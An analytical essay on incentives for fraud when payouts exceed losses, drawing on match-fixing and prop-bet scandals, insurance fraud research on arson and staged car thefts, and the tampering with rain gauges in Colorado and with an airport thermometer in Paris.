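Van Rompuy concluded that the evidence did not justify banning side bets, and that the claim they pose a significant risk "lacks empirical support". He still acknowledged some threat, and cited a few documented cases. In one, the former England player Matt Le Tissier admitted trying to kick the ball out of play straight from kick-off to win a bet.

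The figure of six matches is weaker evidence for his first conclusion than it appears. Sportradar monitored side bets in only a limited number of competitions because it thought fixers were unlikely to use them. On Betfair, side bets were available for only about a tenth of matches. They made up 0.4% of the money traded on football there in October 2014, the same as their share of the suspicious matches. The two figures come from different markets and measure different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But the data give no reason to think that a pound bet on corners was less likely to be corrupt than a pound bet on the result. They do support the narrower claim that organised fixers mostly used the biggest markets.

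Asian bookmakers took more than 70% of football betting turnover, according to estimates, and their customers could bet anonymously and without limits through chains of agents. Fixers with access to these bookmakers had little reason to use a European website that capped bets on yellow cards.

### Alerts in 2025 and 2026

Sportradar found 1,116 suspicious matches across 12 sports in 2025, 1% fewer than the year before (*Integrity in Action 2025*, 2026). It monitored more than a million events, so roughly one in 900 was suspicious.

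The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), which represents regulated bookmakers, counts differently and gets smaller numbers. IBIA's *Sports Betting Integrity Report 2025* lists 300 alerts, including 110 in football, 74 in tennis, 34 each in table tennis and esports, 27 in basketball, 6 in cricket and 2 in baseball. The total was 29% higher than in 2024, but IBIA's *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) attributes the rise to wider monitoring and better analysis, so it is not good evidence that fixing increased. IBIA's *Integrity Report* (2026) lists another 70 alerts for the first quarter of 2026, including 25 in football and 16 in tennis.

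Football's lead may reflect how much football there is to bet on. The table tennis figure is more surprising. All 34 alerts came from events outside the international federation's competitions, and 29 of the 74 tennis alerts came from events outside the main professional tours. These lesser-known events don't have enormous betting markets, but a fixer evidently needs only a market large enough to cover the bribe, and players at obscure events may be cheap to bribe.

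IBIA's report sorts alerts by sport and country but not by type of bet, so it cannot be used to update Van Rompuy's comparison of side bets and main markets.

### The price of a tennis match

Tennis is attractive to fixers because a singles player can lose a match without any help. Most professionals also earn very little. An independent review commissioned by the sport's governing bodies reported in 2018 that only the top 250 to 350 players earned enough to break even.

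At the lowest tier of men's professional tennis, tournaments have offered $15,000 in total prize money. The singles champion typically received $2,160, a second-round loser $258 and a first-round loser $156. Marco Trungelliti, an Argentine player who reported an approach by fixers in 2015, later said they had quoted him $2,000 to $3,000 for a match at this level. The price was $5,000 to $10,000 on the Challenger circuit, one tier up, and $50,000 to $100,000 on the main tour. Novak Djokovic has said that early in his career, people offered his team $200,000 for him to lose a first-round match.

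A player at the bottom tier could therefore earn about as much by losing one match as by winning the whole tournament. The reward for winning a first-round match, Bag and Saha's w, was only about $100, plus some ranking points and the chance of going further. Their minimum bribe is w + dF, so most of a $2,000 bribe must cover the risk of punishment, the player's reluctance, or a share of the profit he bargained for. The main punishment is a ban, but the lost earnings do little to deter a player who loses money every year, however long the ban lasts.

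The bans are long. *ITIA Bans Serbian Tennis Player for 24 Years* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the International Tennis Integrity Agency suspended the Serbian player Stefan Milićević until 2050 for fixing matches and recruiting other players. He had failed to answer the charges. Hanson described the problem of how corruptible players and gamblers find each other, and recruiters solve it.

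Umpires can be worth bribing too. Six of the 16 people in tennis sanctioned in 2025 in cases involving IBIA alerts were umpires. At small tournaments the umpire enters the score into a device that sends it to bookmakers. In 2016 the Guardian reported that umpires had taken bribes to delay entering points for up to a minute, which let gamblers bet on points that were already over without anyone having to change the play.

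Statistical evidence also suggests collusion that may involve no betting. About 104 of the 128 players in a Grand Slam singles draw qualify automatically through their ranking, and even a first-round loser at the 2025 US Open received $110,000. The economists Michael Jetter and Jay Walker analysed more than 370,000 matches and found that men near the ranking cut-off were substantially more likely to beat better-ranked opponents when they badly needed the win and their opponents did not. They found no such pattern among women.

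As in sumo, a player who needs a win may simply try harder. The results for women count against that explanation, since women near the cut-off also have a lot to gain and should try harder too. But men and women play on separate tours with different schedules and opponents, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The sumo evidence is stronger, because the winner appeared to repay the favour the next time the two wrestlers met.

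### Jontay Porter's early exits

In the US, a bet on a detail of a contest, such as one pitch or one player's points, is called a prop bet. The market for these bets grew quickly after a 2018 Supreme Court ruling allowed states to legalise sports betting, so Van Rompuy's figures from 2014 may not describe it well.

Jontay Porter was a little-used player for the Toronto Raptors of the National Basketball Association (NBA). According to prosecutors, he agreed to clear large gambling debts by leaving games early so that his associates could bet on him to fall short of his expected statistics. On 26 January 2024 he left a game after about four minutes, citing an eye injury, and one bettor collected about $40,000 on a $7,000 stake. On 20 March he left after three minutes, saying he was ill. The NBA found that a bettor had staked $80,000 on him to underperform in that game, which would have won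 $1.1 million. The bookmaker froze the bet and did not pay.

The NBA banned Porter for life in April 2024. He pleaded guilty that July to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. One of the gamblers, Timothy McCormack, received a two-year prison sentence in 2025.

A bet that pays $1.1 million on $80,000 implies a probability of about 7%. A bet that a bench player will score fewer points than expected is close to even, so the long odds came from a parlay, a single bet that wins only if several predictions all come true. Four independent even bets have a combined chance of one in 16, and at fair odds a parlay on them pays 16 times the stake. But the predictions about Porter were not independent. If he walked off after three minutes, he would fall short on points, rebounds and assists. The parlay therefore offered long odds on an outcome he could cause just by leaving the game early. Bookmakers can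 lower the payout on predictions that tend to come true together, though they would have to guess how often a player will leave on purpose.

### Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz

In November 2025 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, two pitchers for baseball's Cleveland Guardians. The prosecutors alleged that since May 2023 Clase had been telling gamblers in advance about certain pitches, including some he would deliberately throw outside the strike zone. An umpire calls such a pitch a "ball" unless the batter swings at it. Gamblers could bet on whether a particular pitch would be a ball and on how fast it would be.

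Prosecutors said that Ortiz joined in June 2025. They alleged that he received $5,000 to throw a ball on 15 June and $7,000 to throw another on 27 June, and that Clase received the same amounts for arranging the pitches. The gamblers allegedly won about $26,000 on the first pitch and $37,000 on the second. Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026) reports that prosecutors put the total winnings from both pitchers at $460,000 or more.

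On 7 December 2026 the jury convicted Clase on all four conspiracy charges: wire fraud, honest services wire fraud, money laundering, and influencing sporting contests by bribery. It convicted Ortiz only of conspiring to launder money and acquitted him of the other three charges (TSN, *Guardians pitchers Clase, Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy*, 2026). The verdict therefore does not establish the claims about Ortiz's two pitches. *Dieciocho lanzamientos y un veredicto* (Pereiro, 2026) reports that both men still await sentencing and a decision by Major League Baseball.

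The odds here were not long. About four in ten first pitches to a batter are balls, so at fair odds a winning $1 bet returns about $2.50. The scheme was attractive because one ball rarely affects who wins, and pitchers throw balls all the time, often on purpose. It could still fail. Prosecutors described a May 2025 game in which the gamblers lost about $4,000 because a Los Angeles Dodgers batter swung at one of Clase's bad pitches, which made it a strike.

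### Was the 2015 study wrong?

Van Rompuy expected large bets on small details to arouse suspicion, and the Porter case supports him. The $80,000 bet stood out so much that the bookmaker never paid. Van Rompuy also expected side bets to yield little profit. The $460,000 in the baseball case is substantial, but that total covers two years and is about the same as the largest single bet reported in the basketball conspiracy. For a criminal group with money to stake, the main markets still look better.

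He was less accurate about who would take part. His report suggested that side bets were safer because bookmakers mostly offered them on high-profile events, where players had careers to protect. But Clase was one of the best relief pitchers in baseball, with a five-year, $20 million contract. A large salary deters a player only if he thinks he might get caught, and a deliberately bad pitch looks like an honest mistake.

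The baseball case also shows that statistics based on alerts can miss fixing. If prosecutors are right about the dates, the scheme ran for about two years before anyone stopped it. IBIA recorded only two baseball alerts in 2025, both in the US in the second quarter. They may concern the games of 15 and 27 June, which fall in that quarter, but IBIA's report doesn't identify the games. Monitoring for unusual betting detects large, clumsy bets more easily than small, repeated ones, so alert counts understate how often side bets are fixed.

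A few convictions establish that fixers will use prop bets, but not how common such fixes are, and they are little evidence of whether a prop bet is more likely to be corrupt than a bet on the result. Together with the football data, they suggest that a fixer looks for the largest profit, after paying whoever has to act, that he can collect without being noticed. Long odds help, but it matters more that a bookmaker will accept the bet.

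### Caps and withdrawn bets

The day after prosecutors announced the baseball charges, Major League Baseball said that bookmakers covering more than 98% of the US market had agreed to cap bets on single pitches at $200 and exclude them from parlays.

At fair odds of $2.50 per $1, the maximum bet of $200 on a ball makes a profit of $300. To recover the $10,000 that prosecutors said the gamblers paid for the pitch on 15 June, they would have needed to place maximum bets on it from 34 accounts. To make the $26,000 they allegedly won, they would have needed 87. Recruiting that many people is difficult, and so many identical bets on one pitch would be conspicuous.

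The ban on parlays is as important as the $200 cap because it limits how much a gambler can win from that stake. Without the ban, he could combine the pitch with several other events that he controls, and four even-money bets in a parlay would turn $200 into $3,200.

After the Porter case, US bookmakers agreed before the 2024–25 season to stop offering bets that players on the NBA's lowest-paid short-term and part-time contracts would fall short of their expected statistics. Such players are relatively cheap to bribe, and a player can fall short on purpose much more easily than he can play unusually well. Several states, including Ohio and Maryland, have also banned prop bets on individual college athletes.

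Some European countries had gone further years earlier. According to Van Rompuy, France allowed bets only on an approved list of competitions, and only on the final result or the result of a phase of play. It also excluded some matches in which at least one team had nothing at stake, after suspicious betting on such games. Germany prohibited bets on individual actions during play.

It is hard to tell from the number of alerts whether such limits work. In October 2026 Malta's gambling regulator found that restrictive limits reduce the risk of corrupt betting, and that a bookmaker may report few suspicious bets simply because its controls are tight (*MGA Review*, 2026). But the regulator also found gaps in how companies monitored bets and escalated concerns, which would reduce the number of reports too.

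The main objection to bans is that bettors will place the same bets elsewhere. Van Rompuy thought it "counterintuitive" that a national ban would protect a match when anyone could still bet on it through a bookmaker abroad. Spain abandoned its list of permitted bets in 2013 after demand from operators, and Italy loosened its own rules partly to draw customers away from illegal sites. Regulated bookmakers can identify and report their customers, which many unregulated ones cannot or will not do. A legal bookmaker, for example, froze the $80,000 bet on Porter.

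This objection is strong for bets on the result of a football match, where unregulated bookmakers already accept enormous sums, but weaker for bets on a single pitch. Moving the bet offshore helps a fixer only if someone there will take thousands of dollars on whether the next pitch is a ball. An unregulated bookmaker has even more reason than a legal one to refuse, because it cannot go to the police if a fixer cheats it. A prediction market might be a more likely alternative, since other traders take the opposite side and the exchange loses nothing on the outcome. The objection also applies less to a low cap than to a ban, because a cap lets ordinary fans keep betting small amounts on legal sites, where someone monitors the bets.

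## Fire and car insurance: when a loss is worth more than the property

Fire insurance offers longer odds than almost any bet on sport. Molk (2018), in *Playing with Fire?*, estimates that fire destroys about 0.03% of the value of American homes each year. At that rate, a fair premium for $100,000 of fire cover would be about $30 a year, and an owner whose house burned down would collect more than 3,000 times the premium. Real premiums are higher because they also cover other risks and the insurer's costs, but the odds are still very long. Starting a house fire is also much easier than fixing a football match. Even so, few homeowners commit arson for the insurance money, mainly because an ordinary policy pays them no more than they lost in the fire.

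### How insurers remove the profit

Most property insurance works by indemnity, which limits the payment to the policyholder's actual loss. If the owner of a $100,000 house insures it for $1 million and it burns down, the insurer pays $100,000. The payment minus the loss is zero, however rare fires are, so the owner gains nothing by starting one.

A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, makes the gain slightly negative. American home policies usually set it at $500 or $1,000. That is a good reason to avoid a small kitchen fire, but it matters very little to someone who stands to collect $100,000.

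Insurable interest is the legal requirement that a policyholder would lose something if the insured event happened. It prevents people from buying fire cover on a stranger's house, which they could burn down at no loss to themselves. Some contracts lack these protections. Index insurance pays when a measurement such as rainfall crosses a threshold, regardless of what the policyholder lost, and outsiders can buy insurance against a company's default.

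Home insurers also refuse to pay for a fire that the owner started, but they have to prove he did it. They exclude some losses that a little care would prevent, such as damage from frozen pipes and thefts from a house that has been empty for a long time. They charge more after a claim, although many policyholders don't seem to know this. For many owners, no payment would make up for losing the family home.

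Insurance payouts rarely match the loss exactly. Most American home policies pay the cost of rebuilding, so the owner of a worn-out house can end up with a new one that is worth more. Standard contracts limit the temptation to cause a loss by paying the full rebuilding cost only to owners who rebuild. Owners who take cash instead get the old house's depreciated value.

### An over-insured house

Eighteen US states have "valued policy" laws, which override indemnity when fire destroys a home completely. The insurer must pay the full sum stated in the policy, even if the house was worth less. Supporters think it unfair for an insurer to charge premiums on $100,000 of cover and then pay only $50,000. The laws also avoid disputes over the value of a house that no longer exists. But the payment can far exceed the loss. In one Wisconsin case, the owner received $80,000 for a loss of $25,000.

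Suppose a house would cost $50,000 to replace, and the owner has insured it for $100,000 with a $1,000 deductible. For the table, suppose also that the deductible does not apply when the law requires full payment.

| Fire damage | Ordinary policy pays | Payment minus loss | Policy under a valued policy law pays | Payment minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $9,000 | −$1,000 | $9,000 | −$1,000 |
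| $30,000 | $29,000 | −$1,000 | $29,000 | −$1,000 |
| $50,000 (total loss) | $49,000 | −$1,000 | $100,000 | +$50,000 |

Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, surveys the theory behind such cases. Let x be the loss and t(x) the payment. A policyholder never gains by adding damage as long as:

t(x) − x does not rise as x rises

Each extra dollar of damage costs the owner a dollar, so he has no reason to add damage unless it raises the payment by more than that. The payment minus the loss stays at −$1,000 under the ordinary policy, but under the valued policy law it jumps by $51,000 when the damage becomes total. An owner whose kitchen fire has already done $30,000 of damage would be $51,000 better off if the rest of the house burned down too. He would only have to wait a while before calling the fire brigade, and it would be very hard to prove that he had waited on purpose.

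Burning the house down deliberately is riskier. Suppose investigators prove arson with probability d. The insurer then pays nothing, and the owner loses a $50,000 house and suffers a punishment that he would have paid F to avoid. Ignoring the tiny chance that the house would have burned anyway, arson pays if:

(1 − d) × $50,000 > d × ($50,000 + F)

If F is $200,000, arson is unprofitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in six. With the ordinary policy, an owner who commits arson loses $1,000 even if nobody suspects him.

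### Checking claims and faking evidence

Indemnity works only if the insurer knows how large the loss was. Picard describes two main ways to model this problem. In "costly state verification", the insurer can find out the truth about a claim by paying for an investigation. In "costly state falsification", the claimant spends money or effort to make a false claim convincing.

An insurer that investigated every broken window would have to charge much higher premiums, so insurers check only some claims. They can, for example, pay a flat sum on small claims without checking and investigate every claim above a threshold. The sum has to be flat because if an unchecked claim for $800 paid more than an unchecked claim for $300, anyone with a $300 loss could gain by claiming $800. Or they can investigate claims at random, often enough that the risk of punishment outweighs the gain from a false claim,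 as in Becker's model of crime.

When the threat of investigation deters fraud, the insurer has less reason to investigate. Suppose an investigation costs $400 and saves $10,000 when it exposes a false claim. On average, it pays for itself only if at least 4% of claims are false. If the threat deterred almost everyone, the insurer would lose money on investigations and be tempted to stop, and policyholders who expected it to stop would start cheating again. In models where the insurer cannot commit to keep checking, the share of claims that are false settles at the break-even rate, here 4%. This rate does not depend on how many policyholders are dishonest, provided there are enough of them to make checking worthwhile.

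Bourgeon and Picard (2014), in *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers*, found that letting insurers reduce payments on the honest claims they investigate can deter fraud. The savings can cover the cost of an investigation even when it finds no fraud, which makes the threat to investigate more believable. They conclude that some of this nitpicking is good for society when fraud is a concern, even though some honest claimants lose money.

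An investigation may not help if the claimant has bribed a garage to write a convincing invoice. The insurer can instead make faking damage less profitable by paying only part of each extra dollar claimed. If it pays 80 cents on the dollar, a claimant who spends 85 cents to fake each dollar of damage loses money. But honest people with large losses also get back less than they lost.

Researchers have found clearer signs of fraud in car theft than in house fires. One reason may be that a burned house leaves evidence, while a car that its owner has secretly sold and then reported stolen leaves very little.

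### Stolen cars and the 23rd month

In the late 1980s, Canadian insurers began selling an addition to car policies that deliberately pays owners more than they lost. If someone steals the car or a crash destroys it, the owner gets a new one. Infoassurance, a Canadian consumer website about insurance, gives the example of a car worth $12,000 that would cost $25,000 to replace with a new one. An owner who got rid of that car and reported it stolen would gain up to $13,000, plus whatever he got for it on the black market.

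The cover usually lasted 24 months from the purchase of a new car. Staging a theft in the first few months makes little sense, because the old car is still nearly new and the owner could not resell the replacement for the full dealer's price. The gain is generally largest just before the cover runs out. Marcel Lemay, a senior police officer, described the cover at a 1992 conference on insurance fraud in Montreal as an invitation to have one's car replaced around the 23rd month.

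Bujold, Dionne and Gagné (1997), in *Assurance valeur à neuf et vols d'automobiles*, tested his suspicion on 130,851 Quebec policies from 1992, of which 11,616 included new-price cover. They reasoned that a real thief doesn't know what insurance the owner has, so the cover should not affect genuine thefts. But theft claims became more likely as the cover approached its end. Dionne and Gagné (2000), in *Replacement Cost Endorsement and Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile Insurance*, found the same pattern and attributed it to fraud.

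Bujold and colleagues had been more cautious, because carelessness could also produce the pattern. An owner who would be happy to lose his car may stop locking it. This is moral hazard, a change in behaviour that occurs because someone else bears the loss. The line between carelessness and fraud is not always clear. Bujold and colleagues imagine an owner who leaves the car unlocked with the keys inside, hoping somebody will steal it.

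In *Does Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile theft Insurance Fluctuate with the Business Cycle?*, Dionne and Wang (2011) tried to separate the two by looking at the month of each claim and what the thief took. They used about 1.76 million observations from Taiwan's largest property insurer, on policies written between 2000 and 2007. Theft cover in Taiwan lasts a year and pays what the car was worth at the start of that year, so the profit from a staged theft grows every month as the car loses value.

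If owners bought the cover only because they lived in areas with more theft, their extra claims would be spread evenly over the year. If they became careless, they should have more whole cars stolen and more parts, such as wheels and radios. But if they staged thefts, only whole-car claims should rise, because a claim for a radio isn't worth the trouble of a fraud.

The results are consistent with fraud. Owners with the better cover were significantly more likely than others to claim for a stolen car, but only after the sixth month. Claims for stolen parts did not differ significantly between the two groups in any month.

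Policies with no deductible provided a second test. They paid the car's depreciated value, which the insurer reduced faster than the market price fell. A staged theft was therefore most profitable early in the policy year, and the extra claims appeared before the third month. Claims for stolen parts again showed no such pattern. Riskier owners or a seasonal rise in theft would not easily explain why claims rose late in the policy year for one group and early for the other, in each case when a theft was most profitable.

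The evidence against carelessness is weaker. Dionne and Wang had only about a third as many observations for stolen parts, so they might have missed a modest effect. Some kinds of carelessness, such as leaving the keys in the car, also make the whole car easier to steal but don't much help a thief who wants only the wheels. Even so, fraud is the simplest explanation of both patterns. Dionne and Wang also found that the patterns were stronger in recessions, when owners need the money more.

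Dionne and Wang estimated, however, that fraud made up only about 5% of total claims in Taiwanese car theft insurance. Most owners who could have profited from losing their car evidently didn't try to.

### Did valued policy laws cause more fires?

Insurers have predicted that valued policy laws would lead to arson ever since the first state passed one in 1874. When New Hampshire adopted one in 1885, home insurers refused to sell policies there for five years. Ohio's superintendent of insurance complained that his state's law tempted people to "over-insure" and then burn their property. In 2013 an insurers' association successfully opposed a similar law in Colorado, arguing partly that "arson for profit is the leading cause of property loss". That claim is hard to believe. Molk cites National Fire Protection Association figures showing that deliberate fires of every kind cause about $1 billion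 of property damage a year in the US, while all home fires cause $6.7 billion.

If valued policy laws encourage arson, fires should make up a larger share of claims in states with those laws. Molk tested this prediction on 4.08 million home insurance claims from all 50 states between 2002 and 2011. The records came from a database that insurers use to identify suspicious claims. Each record included the date, the state and the cause: burglary, theft, vandalism, destruction of personal property, or fire and smoke.

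Fires made up a smaller share of claims in states with valued policy laws. Molk controlled for differences in house prices, building costs, incomes, unemployment, empty homes, rainfall, foreclosure rules and region. The odds that a claim was for a fire were still only 83 to 84% as high in states with the laws as in states without them. With the other factors at their averages, his model predicts that fires account for 24.5% of claims in states with the laws and 28.1% in states without them.

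A second test came in May 2008, when Louisiana's Supreme Court decided that the state's valued policy law applied only to "fire insurance", an old type of policy that hardly anyone still bought, and not to ordinary homeowners' insurance. The decision was unexpected because the insurers in the case had not made that argument. It should have made fires less common by removing the profit from burning an over-insured house. But the odds that a Louisiana claim was for a fire rose by about 23% compared with Texas and Mississippi, and by about 54% compared with all the states that kept their laws. The rise began soon after the decision and persisted.

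These results are good evidence against a large wave of arson, but there are several reasons to doubt that the laws actually prevent fires.

Molk measured fires as a share of claims, so a state with many burglaries will appear to have few fires. When he counted fire claims per 100,000 homes instead, states with valued policy laws still had fewer claims, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. He considers this measure less reliable, because insurers choose how many claims to report and the number varies from month to month.

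The test also counts every fire, but the laws change the payment only when fire completely destroys an over-insured home. The database did not reliably record the size of the loss. A few extra arsons could easily go unnoticed among thousands of kitchen fires.

That also makes the apparent benefit suspiciously large. Molk's figures imply that the laws reduce fire claims by about 12%, which would save roughly $250 million of damage a year. A rule that affects so few homes could hardly have that much effect, and some other difference between the states seems a more likely explanation. In Louisiana, for instance, Hurricane Katrina emptied much of New Orleans in 2005. If burglary and vandalism claims were unusually common for a few years and then fell, fire's share of claims would have risen even without more fires. Molk controlled for the statewide proportion of empty homes, but that might remove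 only part of the effect.

### Why there was no wave of arson

Honesty probably explains a good deal. In *Is Investment in Prevention Correlated with Insurance Fraud?*, Feess, Nguyen and Noy (2025) ran an online experiment with 956 participants. Those who suffered a loss could claim more than they had lost, and they knew they could not be punished. About 47% of them inflated the claim, so just over half gave up free money rather than lie. Typing a false number is also far easier than burning down a house, so the share of people willing to commit arson must be much smaller.

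But honesty would keep fires down in states with and without valued policy laws, so it could explain Molk's comparison only if the states with these laws had more honest residents. Most of the laws date from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so that difference would have had to last about a hundred years. It also would not explain Louisiana, where the same people lived before and after the law changed.

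Fear of prosecution has the same limitation, unless insurers investigate more thoroughly where valued policy laws apply. They have reason to, because a false claim on an over-insured house costs them more in those states. But extra investigations deter only people who know about them. Molk thinks it is possible but unlikely that people do, because most know little about how the criminal law works.

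Ignorance is a more promising explanation. Few homeowners are likely to know whether their state has a valued policy law. If almost none do, the laws should have almost no effect on arson, because people can't respond to a reward they have never heard of.

Insurers do know about them, and they can respond before a fire happens. An insurer that will have to pay the full sum in the policy has a good reason to check that the sum isn't too high. If it refuses to insure a $50,000 house for more than $50,000, the owner gets $50,000 for a total loss and makes no profit. The law then has no effect on arson, because no houses are over-insured. But if the limit turns out to be too low, owners may be unable to rebuild.

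This would eliminate the extra fires, but it would not make fires rarer than in other states. For fires to be rarer, Molk must also assume that people in the other states wrongly believe a policy on an over-insured house pays out in full, and so burn houses for money the insurer does not owe them. He found some support for this in the fact that fire claims were more common after house prices had fallen, even though a fall in the price of land does not change what the insurer pays. But the pattern appeared in only some versions of his analysis, and he had no data on how much people had insured their homes for.

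Ignorance and careful insurers are enough to explain why there was no wave of arson, and they help explain why the evidence from cars is different. A driver chooses new-price cover, pays extra for it and can easily find out when it ends. He can also get rid of a car without destroying his home.

### Exaggerating a real loss

Most people who cheat an insurer probably exaggerate a genuine loss rather than cause one. Infoassurance's *Insurance and fraud* lists some common methods, such as including old scratches in a claim after a collision, or adding a few items that a burglar didn't take. Economists call this exaggeration "build-up".

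It is hard to say how much more common exaggerated claims are than arson or staged thefts. The extent of insurance fraud is unknown, according to *Moral hazard in the insurance industry* (van Wolferen, Inbar and Zeelenberg, 2013), and the available American figures allow only a rough comparison. An industry body estimates that at least 10% of property and casualty claims are fraudulent, and Americans pay about $587 billion a year in premiums for this insurance. If fraud accounted for even 1% of that, it would total almost $6 billion. Deliberate fires cause about $1 billion of damage, and many of them are not set to collect insurance. Arson can therefore be only a small part of the total, though the rest includes staged thefts and invented losses as well as exaggeration.

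Exaggerating a claim is attractive because it is so easy. An arsonist has to start a fire and give up a house, while someone who adds $500 to a repair bill only has to write down a different number. The insurer already expects a claim, and the real damage makes the false part harder to spot. Van Wolferen and colleagues also note that many people consider insurance fraud acceptable, and that people often see an insurer as a company that takes their premiums and gives nothing in return.

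Deductibles, which discourage people from causing a loss, can make exaggeration worse. Someone with $900 of damage and a $1,000 deductible receives nothing if he tells the truth, but $500 if he claims for $1,500. Dionne and Gagné (2001), in *Deductible contracts against fraudulent claims*, warned that a higher deductible may encourage cheating for this reason. Feess and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people misreported more often when the deductible was higher.

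## Rain gauges in Colorado and a thermometer in Paris

Index insurance avoids disputes over exaggerated losses by paying according to a measurement, without requiring proof of loss. A rainfall policy, for example, pays when the official gauges record too little rain. A farmer can't stop the rain, but he can tamper with the gauges. In 2016 and 2017, a group of farmers in Colorado covered and broke the gauges and collected about $3 million. In April 2026, the French weather service filed a complaint about suspected tampering with an airport thermometer, after odd readings on two evenings when gamblers had bet on the temperature in Paris.

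### Why insure rainfall instead of crops

To collect on most American crop insurance, a farmer has to show that his harvest was much smaller than usual or sold for a very low price. He can cheat by hiding part of the harvest or exaggerating his past harvests. The Colorado Sun, which investigated the gauge case, also describes a couple of North Carolina tomato growers who faked a hailstorm. They and their associates threw buckets of ice cubes into the fields, beat down the plants and photographed the damage. The group took in $9 million between 1997 and 2001.

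Damage to pasture is even harder to check, because nobody weighs the grass that cattle eat. In 2007 the US government introduced an insurance policy for pasture and forage whose payouts depend only on measured precipitation. Farmers had enrolled 98 million acres by 2018 and 291 million by 2023.

The insurer saves the cost of inspecting fields, and the farmer has no reason to neglect his own. Picard's condition for fire insurance was that the payment minus the loss should not rise as the loss rises. A rainfall policy meets this condition because it pays the same whether the grass lives or dies, so a farmer who ruins $1,000 worth of grass is $1,000 worse off. But payments match losses poorly. A farmer who loses his grass in a season when the gauges recorded plenty of rain gets nothing.

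Gamblers had reasoned the same way long before. In 1871 the New York Times reported that speculators sometimes blocked the pipes of rain gauges. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska quotes a newspaper's later view that betting on the monsoon in late nineteenth-century India left "no opportunity for cheating", since no one could make it rain. In the 1920s, when Americans bet on the hourly temperatures printed in newspapers, gamblers offered government weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify them.

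A rainfall policy lacks the protection that indemnity gives. If a farmer blocks the gauges so that they record a drought that never happened, the whole payment is profit. A wet season is the best time to cheat, because the farmer also gets a good crop.

### From gauges to payments

Government weather observers divide the region into squares 17 miles on a side, each with at least four reliable weather stations. The farmer chooses a two-month period, such as April and May, and a trigger, such as 80% of the square's long-run average precipitation. The policy pays if the recorded total is at or below the trigger.

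Suppose, for simplicity, that the index is the plain average of four gauges, and that a policy pays in proportion to the shortfall below 80%, up to $2,000 if the index is zero. In a season of normal rain, the index is 100% and the farmer gets nothing. If he blocks one gauge for the whole two months, the index falls to 75% and the policy pays $125. Blocking a second gauge lowers it to 50% and raises the payment to $750. He can also block several gauges for only part of the time by covering them before each storm.

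The premium for $2,000 of cover might be about $200. If that is a fair price, the insurer pays out a tenth of the maximum on average. The government pays about half the premium, so the farmer gets odds twice as good as a fair bet would give him. He doesn't owe his $100 until the season is over, and if the policy pays, he can take the premium out of the payment. He therefore needs no money up front, whereas a fixer usually needs some stake even at long odds.

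Tampering also takes the same effort however much insurance a policyholder has, because putting a pan over one gauge lowers the index for every policy in the grid square.

### Cake pans, silicone and disc blades

Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers raised cattle and grew fodder near Springfield, in the dry south-eastern corner of Colorado. According to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, 2024), they and others tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. Esch covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires, or detached and tipped over the bucket that collected the rain. Jagers usually laid a blade from a disc harrow, a machine for breaking up soil, over a gauge in Lamar.

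This type of gauge funnels rain into a small bucket, which tips and sends an electrical signal each time it collects a hundredth of an inch. A covered gauge sends no signal, just like a working gauge on a dry day, so a false reading looked like ordinary weather for the area.

The physical damage was much easier to notice. On New Year's Day 2017 a maintenance crew in Syracuse, Kansas, found that someone had cut the gauge's signal wires. In March a weather service employee found a hole punched in a rain collector in La Junta, Colorado, and staff found a cake pan covering the gauge in Springfield. By the end of April, field technicians had filed more than a dozen repair requests for this kind of damage. Storms that seemed to leave no rain also puzzled forecasters. Jennifer Stark, who ran the regional weather office, said it had not occurred to her or her staff that people were responsible.

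Investigators at the Department of Agriculture had meanwhile seen warning signs in the insurance data, and contacted the weather office in early 2017. The payments continued despite both discoveries, and by the end of June the group had collected about $3 million. The payments were of limited use in finding the culprits, because innocent farmers in the same squares might also have received money for the false drought.

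Much of the evidence came from an accomplice, Mark Fox, a farmhand whom Esch sent out to cover gauges before rainstorms. After leaving the job, Fox began blackmailing Esch, who paid at least $28,000 in bail and cash and later bailed him out again after Fox had asked for $46,000. Fox still became an official whistleblower by bringing a civil case on the government's behalf in December 2020. He died in 2023 after escaping from jail, where he was being held on unrelated charges, and his estate received about $500,000 of the settlement. Hanson's point that accomplices make sabotage riskier fits this case, since the scheme needed several people to cover gauges over a wide area.

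Esch and Jagers pleaded guilty. Together they agreed to pay $6.6 million, of which $3.1 million was restitution and $3.5 million settled civil claims. Esch served two months and Jagers served six. In the civil settlement they admitted nothing beyond their guilty pleas. Jagers's son, who had put the cake pan over the Springfield gauge, got three years of probation and had to pay $11,000.

On those terms, the scheme earns $3 million, and getting caught costs $6.6 million. Ignoring prison, a risk-neutral farmer would go ahead if the chance of getting caught was below about 45%. The real gains may have been larger. Fox said the tampering dated back to at least 2010, but legal time limits kept prosecutors from pursuing the earlier years. He was a blackmailer with a share of the settlement at stake, so his word is weak evidence. If he was right, though, nobody caught the group for more than six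 years.

### Two warm evenings in Paris

Polymarket lists bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day. Until 19 April 2026, it settled them with readings from a single station run by the French weather service, Météo-France, at Charles de Gaulle airport.

Euronews (2026) reports that the temperature there rose by 4C in 12 minutes on the evening of 6 April. The second jump, on 15 April, was larger. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature had reached 18.8C in the late afternoon and begun to fall, then rose from 16.9C to 21.9C in 12 minutes while humidity dropped sharply. Each spike set the station's high for that day.

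One trader had bet that 18C would not be the highest temperature on 15 April. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), the trader staked $119 and made a profit of $21,398. Those figures imply a price of about 0.55 cents per $1 of payout, or a chance of about one in 180. A bet on the weather can get that cheap because trading continues after the day's high seems to have passed. By mid-evening in April the air is normally cooling, and hardly anyone expects a new high.

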